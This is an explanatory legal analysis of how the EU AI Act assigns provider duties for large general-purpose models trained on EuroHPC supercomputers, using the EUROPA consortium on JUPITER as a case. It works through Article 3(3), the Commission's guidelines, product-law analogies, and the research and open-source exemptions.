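# Who is the provider under the EU AI Act when a systemic-risk model is trained on EuroHPC supercomputers

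## EuroHPC compute and the EU rules for large AI models

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers, shares their cost with European governments, and gives researchers and companies time on them. A growing part of that time goes to training AI models. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of any large, versatile AI model, and adds heavier duties for the most capable ones. When a team trains such a model on a EuroHPC machine, several organisations are involved, and the Act's duties fall on whichever of them is the provider.

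In late 2026, a consortium called EUROPA was preparing to train a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany (Simpson, 2026, *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*). EUROPA consists of the Italian company Domyn and two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. EUROPA shares JUPITER with hundreds of other projects.

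### Who owns the machines and who pays

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) dates from 2018 and has its seat in Luxembourg. Its board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). Under its access principles (EuroHPC JU, 2021), the JU owns or co-owns the supercomputers it acquires and entrusts their operation to national supercomputing centres. The legal texts call these centres "hosting entities"; a plainer name is "hosting centres".

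The money for EuroHPC supercomputers comes partly from the EU budget and partly from the countries that want the machines. EuroHPC JU (2024) capped the EU's contribution to each AI-optimised machine at €200 million, with some room for increases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that the JU and six countries are jointly paying €388 million for LUMI-AI, a machine on order for Finland.

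The EU's share of computing time on a EuroHPC supercomputer is proportional to its share of the cost, and the governing board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) decides who may use that time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts the JU's share at 35% of capacity on the smaller machines and up to 50% on the larger ones of the first generation. The countries that paid the rest allocate the remaining hours under their own rules, so projects with national and EU allocations can run on the same machine at the same time.

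The four machines that matter most for large AI models appear below, along with the next one due. The ranks are from the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, as reported by EuroHPC JU. *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) gives JUPITER's chip count, and *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) gives the 2027 date for Alice Recoque.

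| Machine | Site | Operator | Main AI chips | TOP500 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 5 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | CSC | AMD Instinct | 11 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | CINECA | 13,824 Nvidia Ampere | 13 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Nvidia Hopper | 18 |
| Alice Recoque | Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Jules Verne consortium (France, with the Netherlands and Greece) | AMD MI430X | expected in 2027 |

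JUPITER was the first European machine to reach the exascale, a billion billion (10^18) operations per second. Alice Recoque should be the second.

An AI Factory is one of these supercomputers, new or upgraded for AI, together with the data facilities, training courses and support staff around it. The JU launched the programme in 2024, and its call listed large-scale training of general-purpose AI models among the aims. By June 2026 there were 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas". For a team that wants to train a model, an AI Factory is mostly a way to get access to the same machines, with its own application forms and more help for newcomers.

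Private-led consortia will build and run the AI gigafactories, and the JU and some of its member states will buy part of the computing time, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. The public side will therefore be a large customer of these data centres rather than their owner. The JU hopes to choose up to seven in early 2027, with operation to start within 18 months. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had moved the deadline for bids to 3 December because none had come in. Until the first gigafactory opens, large European public training runs will use the machines in the table.

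### From application to weights

A team first chooses an access call. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech hosting centre IT4Innovations, lists separate routes for testing code, developing code, large conventional computing projects, and AI. The AI routes depend on the type of applicant. Companies apply under three industrial modes. The largest, Large Scale, is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour) and lasts at most a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Access is free for small firms and start-ups.

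A university consortium would more naturally apply through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Its purposes include foundation models and large language models. It is open to academic and public-sector users, and to industrial users who take part in EU-funded research projects. The call is permanently open, with six cut-off dates in 2026, the last on 11 December.

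After a cut-off, the centres' technical staff and outside experts review the proposals for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Successful teams get access to a machine within a month and keep their allocation for six months. The JU accepts applications from EU-funded research projects without further evaluation and gives them priority.

Six months on a shared machine leaves little time to train a very large model, and the available computing time is limited too. The JU reserves up to 25% of its share of access time for AI for science. Where that share is half the machine, all the science projects together get at most an eighth of the machine's time. Teams that need more can apply for Extreme Scale access, which IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists as 100,000 to 3,000,000 node hours over twelve months. A node is one server, and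 on JUPITER each holds four of the Nvidia chips. Peer review for Extreme Scale access takes about six months.

The EUROPA consortium won access to EuroHPC compute by a different route, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that the Commission and the JU opened in February 2026 to select a single project. The winner was offered up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for one year to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). On 19 June, the Commission announced that the Domyn-led consortium had won (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its model is to be open-source and cover all 24 official EU languages. According to Simpson, the terms also require strict compliance with the AI Act.

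Once the JU approves an application, the hosting centre takes over. At Vega, the EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, successful applicants return a data protection form and a public key, which replaces a password, according to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*. Support staff add the key to the login system, and the team can then connect from its own offices.

From then on the centre keeps the machine running and schedules the jobs that users submit. The team decides what those jobs compute. Simpson's account shows how much work that leaves the team. JUPITER was designed for science in general, and the links between its servers are 36 times slower than the link between each GPU and its own processor, which is a serious handicap for a model spread over hundreds of chips. The consortium rewrote parts of its training software to get round this, raising the speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens (fragments of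 text) per second per GPU.

Hosting centres sometimes provide more than computing time. AI Factories offer expert support to industrial users, and some centres lend staff to the consortia that train models, such as OpenEuroLLM, which trains open language models for European languages. In *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, on OpenEuroLLM's website, Thomas van Osch describes pretraining models across several European supercomputers. Van Osch works for SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer and is part of the consortium behind Alice Recoque. One institution can therefore include both people who run supercomputers and people who train models on them.

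When the allocation ends, the team leaves with the weights, the learned parameters that in effect are the model. An older version of HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* gave users at most a month to copy their data off the machine, during which they could not run new jobs, and three months to file a final report. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the general conditions: users acknowledge the resources in their publications, contribute to dissemination events, and submit the report. Individual calls can add conditions, as the Grand Challenge did. None of these terms requires the centre to keep, publish or support the model afterwards.

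A company can also pay to use these publicly funded machines instead of receiving a free allocation. The JU's list of machines refers anyone interested in "pay per use" to the hosting centre.

### The Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly deals with uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, down to uses that carry little or no risk. Large models fit badly into this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses, most of which its maker never sees. The Act therefore has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These rules apply to the model itself, however people later use it.

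The duties come in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it made and tested the model, inform companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Their providers must also test for dangerous capabilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. An open-source model that passes this threshold loses the paperwork exemption.

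Both tiers apply to the provider, which is, in short, whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The rules for general-purpose models place no duties on the computer's owner, the funder or the research partner unless one of them is the provider.

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but for general-purpose models only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information, order changes and impose fines. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so EUROPA is preparing its model under rules that the Commission can already enforce. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a recognised way to show that they meet the duties.

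The Commission has an odd combination of roles in EuroHPC models. It sits on the JU's governing board, launched the Grand Challenge, picked the winner, and is the only authority that could fine the provider of the resulting model.

### Four candidates

Four kinds of organisation could, on the face of it, be the provider of a model trained on a EuroHPC supercomputer. The hosting centre runs the machine on which the model is trained. The JU owns all or part of the machine, selects the projects and gives them free computing time. The consortium designs the model, prepares the data and does the training. However, a consortium is often only a contract between its members, with no legal existence, and usually acts through one member, the coordinator. The fourth candidate is a firm that invests alongside the public money by paying for compute, supplying engineers or developing the finished model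 further.

The Act gives little direct help in choosing the provider because its rules suit a different arrangement, in which one company employs the engineers, controls the computers, pays the bills and sells the result under its own brand. Simpson notes that developers of models this size usually operate their own clusters or rent them for exclusive use. Renting alone raises little difficulty, since few people would call a cloud company the provider of every model its customers train. EuroHPC is a harder case because it provides computing time for free, selects users on merit and, in the Grand Challenge, set a minimum model size and required the model to be open. This looks a little like having a model developed, which the definition of a provider also covers.

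Publication also makes the provider harder to identify. When a company sells a model, it is clear who put it on the market. A consortium may instead post the weights for free on a public website, under a project name that belongs to no legal person, as the grant ends and staff move to other work. A company leads EUROPA, but a consortium of universities may have no member with an obvious commercial interest in the model, and the Act ties its duties to supply "in the course of a commercial activity".

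## How the AI Act decides who the provider is

Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines the provider for both finished AI systems and general-purpose models. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked. For a general-purpose model the definition has five elements, and a supplier of computing time meets only the one about what kind of body a provider can be.

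| Element | Wording in Article 3(3) | Does a supplier of computing time meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of body | "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" | Yes |
| Developing a model | "develops" | No: the users decide what the machine computes |
| Having one developed | "has" a model "developed" | No, unless the supplier orders the model for itself |
| Release | "places it on the market", paid or free | No: the team takes the weights away and publishes them |
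| Name | "under its own name or trademark" | No: the model carries the team's name or the project's |

### The elements of the definition

Almost any individual or organisation can be a provider, including companies, universities, ministries and EU bodies. Article 2(1) extends the rules to providers outside the EU that release models in the EU. The Act has no general exemption for public or non-profit organisations.

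The words "or other body" matter most to consortia without legal personality, which cannot own property or go to court in their own name. Article 3 uses the longer list containing these words to define the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system), while an importer, a distributor and an authorised representative (the EU agent of a foreign provider) must each be "a natural or legal person". This suggests that a provider need not be a legal person. The inference is not very strong, because the longer list is standard wording in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also uses it to define the "controller" of personal data, and the list's main purpose may be to cover public offices of every legal form.

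The Act does not define "develop". In ordinary usage, a model's developer chooses the design and the data, runs the training and decides when the result is good enough. According to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its first large pre-training run. Whoever directs that run therefore has a strong claim to be the developer. On a EuroHPC machine, that is the team training the model, not the hosting centre.

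The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give no example of a supplier of training hardware, but two passages support treating the developer as the provider. A developer who uploads a model to another company's online repository is the provider, even though downloads depend on that company's servers. According to a footnote, when a customer fine-tunes a model through its owner's online interface, the Commission may consider who controls the weights to decide which of them modified the model. On a EuroHPC machine, the weights are stored on the centre's disks during training, but the team training the model controls them.

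The Act also has no lesser role that would cover the centre. Article 3(8) lists the "operators" as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Companies that rent out or lend computers are not on the list, and importers and distributors appear in the Act only in connection with AI systems, not models.

An organisation has a model developed when it orders the model from someone else. In the Commission's example, the other party develops the model "on its behalf", meaning the customer's. Funders who give a team free computing time are not normally in the customer's position, because the team trains the model for its own purposes and the funder receives a report and an acknowledgement, not a model. That would change if the EuroHPC JU ordered a model for itself and released it as its own.

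Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. The model can be supplied as a download, through an online interface or as a physical copy. The relevant name is the one under which the model is released, so a team that thanks the JU in its publications does not release the model in the JU's name by doing so.

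### Whether a developer must also release the model

Article 3(3) is grammatically ambiguous. It defines a provider as a body that "develops" a model "or that has" one "developed and places it on the market" under its own name. The conditions about release and name could apply to both kinds of provider or only to the second. If they apply only to the second, everyone who develops a model is a provider, whether or not they release it, and a university lab that trains a model under contract is a provider alongside its client. The repeated "that" somewhat supports this reading, because it seems to open a separate clause.

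Most other evidence favours applying the conditions of release and name both to those who develop a model and to those who have one developed. Article 2(1) covers providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, so if the conditions didn't apply to developers, one that never released anything would be a provider with no duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines restates the definition without the repeated "that", so the conditions naturally apply to both. When a contractor develops a model for a client, the Commission names only the client as provider, which would be wrong if development alone were enough.

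The answer is the same under product law. The Blue Guide (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, defines a manufacturer in nearly the same terms as the AI Act defines a provider. It describes the definition as "two cumulative conditions": making the product (or having it made) and marketing it under one's own name. The English text of that definition has a comma before "and places it on the market" that Article 3(3) lacks, but the missing comma is a weak reason to think that lawmakers wanted a different rule for AI.

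Some of a provider's duties begin before anyone has placed the model on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and it can learn this while training is still under way. For these early duties, the provider can only sensibly be the body that is developing the model, or having it developed, and intends to release it. A consortium using a EuroHPC machine therefore needs to know, before the main training run, who will release its model.

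### The Commission's four examples

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. A consortium that disagrees with the guidelines will first have to persuade the Commission.

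Paragraph 51 of the guidelines sets out four situations:

- Actor A develops a model and releases it. A is the provider.
- Actor B develops a model on A's behalf, and A releases it. A is the provider.
- Actor A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that actor C runs. A is the provider.
- A consortium has a model developed for it by several people or organisations and releases it. The coordinator is "usually" the provider, but the consortium itself may be, and the answer depends on the case.

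A few paragraphs after the contractor example, the Commission reaches what looks like the opposite result. If one organisation develops a model and supplies it to another in the EU, which builds it into a product, the first organisation is the provider of the model. The cases differ in whose project the model was. A company that orders a model from a university and releases it under its own brand is the provider. But if the university trained the model for its own purposes and then supplied it to the company, the university is the provider, assuming the supply counts as commercial.

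In the consortium example, the group "has" the model developed "for it". This is the ordering route of Article 3(3), with the consortium as customer and, presumably, its members as contractors. The Commission says the coordinator is usually the provider, although one would expect it to be the consortium, as the customer. The Commission doesn't give a reason or define "coordinator". Freshfields writes "typically" in its summary, also without explanation.

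The coordinator is usually treated as the provider, most likely for practical reasons. It is normally an established institution that the AI Office can write to and that can pay a fine, and it often publishes the results. But it may be a university office that manages the budget and does no work on the model. Nothing in Article 3(3) makes an organisation a provider because it manages a budget. A coordinator that took no part in training or releasing the model would have a good argument that it is an exception.

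The Commission could have explained the consortium example when it revised its draft guidelines, but it only changed "individuals and/or organisations" to "individuals or organisations". The AI Office had published the draft for comment in April and May 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The Commission did revise other parts, raising the indicative compute threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP and moving two other examples, about companies that modify a model or build one into a product, to other parts of the text.

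The final version made two small changes to the draft that bear on the definition. In the contractor example, it changed a model developed "for" the client to one developed "on its behalf", which is a little narrower. It also restored the words "under its own name or trademark", which the draft had left out when quoting Article 3(3). Even so, a name does not decide who the provider is in any of the four examples.

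### What product law adds

The Commission uses the Blue Guide to explain what placing a model on the market means and when a modified product counts as a new one. It does not cite the Blue Guide in its examples of providers, so the comparison between provider and manufacturer is an argument, not official guidance. The comparison is still the best help available because the two definitions are so close.

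In product law, the manufacturer is usually whoever's name is on the product. A company that sells a kettle under its own brand is the manufacturer even if another firm designed and built it. The company may subcontract all the work, but it must keep overall control and obtain the information it needs. It cannot pass its responsibility to the subcontractor. It must also hold the technical documentation, although the test certificates may be in someone else's name.

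These rules suggest that consortium partners can divide the work however they like, but cannot agree that somebody other than the provider will answer to the Commission. They also suggest that a partner should not put its name on a model unless it can get the records from everyone who trained it. Getting those records is harder for a consortium than for a kettle company, which can require them in a purchase contract and withhold payment.

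The analogy has limits. A manufacturer is always a natural or legal person, so the Blue Guide cannot settle whether an unincorporated consortium can be a provider. Manufacturers must also put their name and postal address on the product or its packaging, but a file of model weights may carry no name.

Product law also treats a firm as the manufacturer if it only packs or labels a finished product under its own brand. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, but the Act has none for general-purpose models. A company that only renames somebody else's model has neither developed it nor had it developed. Under the guidelines, a company that changes an existing model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's usual test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute.

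The sharpest conflict concerns coordinators, which have no equivalent in the Blue Guide's account of the manufacturer. Suppose a university coordinates a project, and a partner company that did much of the training releases the model under its own brand. Product law would make the company responsible, while the Commission's position that the coordinator is usually the provider would make it the university. The company is the better answer because Article 3(3) mentions the name but not coordination, and the Commission writes that its examples should be read in line with Article 3(3).

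### Cases the examples leave out

If a company and two research institutes publish a model under all their names, and each helped to develop it, then each is a provider on a literal reading of the Act. The Commission would probably start with the coordinator, which for EUROPA would be Domyn.

The owner of each name also matters. A Fraunhofer institute is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which is the legal person. A project name such as EUROPA might belong to nobody, or one partner might have registered it as a trademark. In that case, the model would be released under that partner's trademark even if the partner's own name appeared nowhere.

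Some collaborations never appoint a coordinator. Others have one only for the length of the grant and release the model, or a better version of it, after the grant ends. The Commission's alternative is to treat the consortium itself as the provider, but a consortium that existed only for the grant may have ended too. The provider then has to be identified from the release, based on who published the weights, from whose account and under what name. The account may belong to an individual researcher. The Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons, but a researcher who uploads a model at work would ordinarily be acting for an employer, so the university or company is the more plausible provider.

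**A consortium without legal personality.** The words "other body" leave room for a consortium without legal personality to be a provider. The Commission accepts that a consortium might be one and sets no condition on its legal form. But the AI Office needs someone to answer its letters, keep the documentation and pay any fine, and a group with no legal existence can do these things only through its members. The Act does not specify which members would have to pay or in what shares, so that would depend on national law and the contract between the partners. A consortium that wants to be the provider in its own right would do much better to set up a company or an association first.

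Article 3(3) does not limit a model to one provider. The Commission accepts that there can be several providers along a chain, with the original developer responsible for the original model and a company that heavily alters it responsible for the altered version. Lawmakers have also accepted that companies in the same group can be separate providers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, refers to a model and a system from different "providers that form part of the same undertaking". But in all these cases each provider has its own product.

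Two providers of the same model would be harder to fit into the Act. The GDPR requires joint controllers of personal data to agree who will do what, but the AI Act has no such rule for joint providers. For high-risk systems, a second company that becomes the provider by changing a system replaces the first as that system's provider. Joint providers of a general-purpose model are therefore possible under the Act's wording but awkward in practice. The Commission can avoid the problem by treating the coordinator as the provider, though other members whose names are on the release cannot be sure that it always will.

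### Changes since July 2025

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the definition of a provider in Article 3(3). The Omnibus, the first set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It mainly postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. It also rewrites the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and adds definitions for small and mid-sized companies.

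The guidelines have not changed either. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), has the July 2025 version, and no revision had appeared by early December 2026. The Commission has promised to review the text as technology and markets develop, so it could change its position on consortia without new legislation. The Court of Justice could also overrule that position.

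### A procedure for finding the provider

The following steps start with whose name the model carries and who developed it, as Article 3(3) does. Where those two do not settle who the provider is, the steps use the Commission's preference for the coordinator.

1. Find the first release of the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If there has been none and nobody plans one, nobody has a provider's duties.
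2. List the names and trademarks on the release, or those that the partners plan to use, and find out who owns each of them. Include the project's own name.
3. For each owner, ask whether it developed the model or had somebody develop it on its behalf. Cross out any that supplied only computing time, money or a place to download the model.
4. If one body remains, it is the provider, whatever the partners' contract says.
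5. If several remain, or none, start with the coordinator. Treat it as the provider unless it had no real part in developing or releasing the model.
6. If there is no coordinator, or the coordinator drops out at step 5, ask whether the consortium itself released the model. If it did and has legal personality, it is the provider. If it has none, it may still be the provider, but every member that helped to develop and release the model should be ready to answer to the AI Office.
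7. If somebody later modifies the model significantly, start again for the modified version.

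## When a free research release counts as placing a model on the market

A university that trains a model on free public compute and gives away the weights can still be placing it on the market, and so have the duties of a provider. The Act's test does not depend on price, and a university can act commercially without selling anything.

A release places a model on the market under Article 3(9) and (10) of the AI Act if it is the first "making available" of the model on the EU market. This requires someone to supply the model for the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity".

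### What makes a university's activity commercial

The Commission's Blue Guide explains these conditions for products in general. Supplying a finished product means offering or agreeing to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it, and gifts and loans count as well as sales. Uploading weights under a licence that lets anyone download them clearly fits this description. The supplier must also direct the offer at users in the EU, for example through the languages it uses. A website that is merely accessible from the EU is not enough, but a European consortium releasing a model for European languages could hardly argue that its offer is not directed at EU users.

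Disputes will usually be about whether the release is a commercial activity, which the Blue Guide describes as providing goods "in a business related context". Non-profit organisations can operate in such a context too. Whether a supply is commercial depends on the case, including factors such as how regularly the organisation supplies products, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial.

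A single model published with a paper, so that others can check the results, is an occasional supply with a scientific aim. A series of models with regular updates and instructions for software developers looks much more commercial, even if every download is free. The nature of the product also makes a university's release look more commercial, since other organisations can build a general-purpose model into almost anything. Reviewers assess EuroHPC proposals for innovation and impact, so a proposal that promised wide use by European companies is written evidence of the team's intentions.

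Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that "commercial" covers professional activity in general. They point out that the Act lists public authorities among possible providers, protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and regulates many uses of AI in government. They argue that the Act would fail in its purpose if "commercial" excluded public bodies.

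That argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act also applies to anyone who "puts into service" an AI system, and Article 3(11) defines that term without a commercial condition. A ministry that builds its own software for deciding benefit claims would be covered even if "commercial" had a narrow meaning. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, so the commercial condition does limit the Act's reach there. Wernick and Meding themselves note that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, although they do not think this takes publication outside the Act. They also note that there is no case law. A university that makes an isolated, purely scientific release therefore has a reasonable argument that it has not placed a model on the market, but that argument could fail.

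### The Commission's list of releases

In paragraph 53 of its guidelines, the European Commission gives nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Six concern a first release of the model itself:

- in a software library or package
- through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model remotely
- as an upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download
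- as a physical copy
- through a cloud computing service
- as a copy on a customer's own computers.

Two more concern products that contain the model, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. The last concerns internal use.

Research teams that post weights on Hugging Face fit the repository example, and the Commission makes no exception for universities. However, paragraph 54 says the examples should be interpreted in line with Article 3(10) and the Blue Guide, so an upload still needs a commercial context to count as a placing on the market. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk FAQ likewise says only that an open-source release "can constitute" a placing on the market.

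Under the internal-use example, an organisation can place a model on the market without releasing it, if it uses the model for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A university hospital that sorted referrals with the consortium's model, or a university that screened applicants with it, would probably be covered.

Product law usually treats a product made for one's own use as not placed on the market. The Commission instead relies on recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law, which help interpret it but are not binding. The recital exempts a provider that uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission in effect treats internal use that fails either condition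 as placing the model on the market.

Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this covers most serious internal use, because a model needs an interface and access to other tools before it can do much. Pistillo accepts that models outside such systems would remain exempt until release. For a consortium, the practical distinction is between testing a model in the laboratory and relying on it for everyday operations.

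### Where the research exclusions end

The Act has three provisions that protect research on models.

| Provision | What it excludes | Where the exclusion ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development | When the model has any other purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release | When somebody places the model on the market or puts it into service |
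| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping before release, which do not count as general-purpose models | When somebody places the model on the market |

Article 2(8) and the definition in Article 3(63) protect a team's supercomputer experiments before a model is released, but they do not exempt the release itself. The team still has a duty to notify the Commission early about a systemic-risk model it intends to publish.

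Only Article 2(6) could exempt a model from the Act after others have received it. Wernick and Meding doubt that it applies to general-purpose models, for which the Act seems to have separate research rules. The European Commission evidently thinks it does, since it cites Article 2(6) in its FAQ answer on which general-purpose models the Act regulates.

It is more doubtful that Article 2(6) covers publication, because it mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market. Wernick and Meding conclude that it covers in-house research and direct use by a research collaborator, but that a team loses the exclusion when it publishes its model. Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish code and models with their papers, so on this reading researchers would lose the exclusion by doing an ordinary part of their work.

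The words "sole purpose" are a further obstacle. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) as requiring that the developer build the model specifically for scientific research and that nobody deploy it for anything else. A general-purpose model does not easily meet these conditions, since much of its value comes from its range of uses. If the team publishes it under an open-source licence, that licence also lets any company use the model commercially.

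The Act does not define scientific research either, but recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo explains the difference using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work on scaling up production is product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to study how neural networks compute would be scientific, but improving the abilities of a model meant for wide use would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is a poor guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is a very large project that still counts as science. A consortium training a frontier-sized model could make the same argument, but it would still have to explain why a competitive European model is not a product.

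Recital 109 describes a broader exemption, under which people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply with the duties of model providers. The word "or" suggests that a scientific purpose at either stage would be enough. Pistillo objects that a recital cannot override an article, as the Court of Justice has often held. A university can therefore cite the recital to support its case but cannot rely on it alone.

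According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission recognised in its Omnibus proposal of late 2025 that guidelines were needed on the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), mainly because of medical research. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, also reports that stakeholders asked for more detailed clarification of these exemptions.

### Footnote 4 and recital 97

Universities can find some encouragement in footnote 4 of the guidelines, where the European Commission explains why it raised the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Several of its earlier reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP. Because non-commercial actors, such as academic groups, had trained these models only for research, the Commission considered the models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act".

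The Commission thus appears not to regard purely academic models as the Act's main target, which matters because it alone enforces these rules. But it was choosing a threshold, not creating an exemption, and its footnote is about small models, each of which had used less than a hundredth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The footnote also describes models that were for research only, which would be an odd way to describe a model published for everyone to use.

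Under Recital 97, however, general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. This statement directly follows the exception for purely internal processes, so the most natural reading is that systemic-risk models do not qualify for that exception. The next sentence still excludes models used solely for research before their release, which Wernick and Meding read as a research exception for systemic-risk models. The obligations therefore do not seem to apply to a systemic-risk research model that is never released.

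Neither text is binding, but recital 97 carries more weight because the European Parliament and the Council adopted it with the Act, while the Commission can change its footnote at any time. The recital cannot override the words "commercial activity" in Article 3(10), so a non-commercial release of a very large model remains possible in theory. In a doubtful case, though, the recital gives the AI Office a good reason to treat the release as commercial. A consortium could reasonably cite footnote 4 for a small research model, but would be unwise to rely on it when planning a release above 10^25 FLOP.

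### The open-source exemption

If a release counts as placing the model on the market, the provider of an open-source model below the systemic-risk tier is still exempt from some duties. Under Article 53(2), it does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) also exempts non-EU providers from appointing a representative in the EU, which makes no difference to a European university. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because open weights reveal little about that data.

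The team must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission accepts conditions that require users to credit the authors or share modified versions on similar terms. It also accepts reasonable identity checks, and proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. It does not accept:

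- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistribution
- an extra licence for services with many users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The provider must not monetise access to the model either. A release fails this condition if academics use the model for free while companies pay, if users must buy support to make it work, or if it is available only on a website that charges or shows paid advertisements. It also fails if the provider collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. The provider may sell optional services, including premium versions, as long as the model itself stays free.

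These conditions also bear on the meaning of commercial activity. Providers earn nothing from access to open-source models that qualify for the exemption, yet the Act treats some of these models as placed on the market, since otherwise the exemption would be pointless. Giving a model away therefore does not by itself keep it from being placed on the market. This does not prove that university releases are commercial, because companies also give models away.

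The open-source exemption does not apply above the systemic-risk threshold, even if the licence is fully open. The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and innovation, and publishing the weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is for. Both reasons are weak for a dangerous model. People cannot tell from published weights which tests the provider ran or what it did about the results, and the provider cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

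Article 2(12) separately excludes open-source AI systems from the Act, but this exclusion does not cover general-purpose models or high-risk systems.

### Four ways of sharing a model

Suppose that a consortium of universities has trained a general-purpose model on a EuroHPC machine and is deciding what to do with the weights.

If the consortium uploads the weights to a public repository under an open-source licence, the release matches one of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. The licence also almost rules out the argument that the model exists solely for research. The remaining defence is that the release is occasional and non-commercial. That might succeed for a modest model published with a paper, but it would be weak for a systemic-risk model that the partners promote to European industry, and weaker still for EUROPA, whose leader is a company. The consortium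 could rely on the open-source exemption only if the model fell below the systemic-risk tier.

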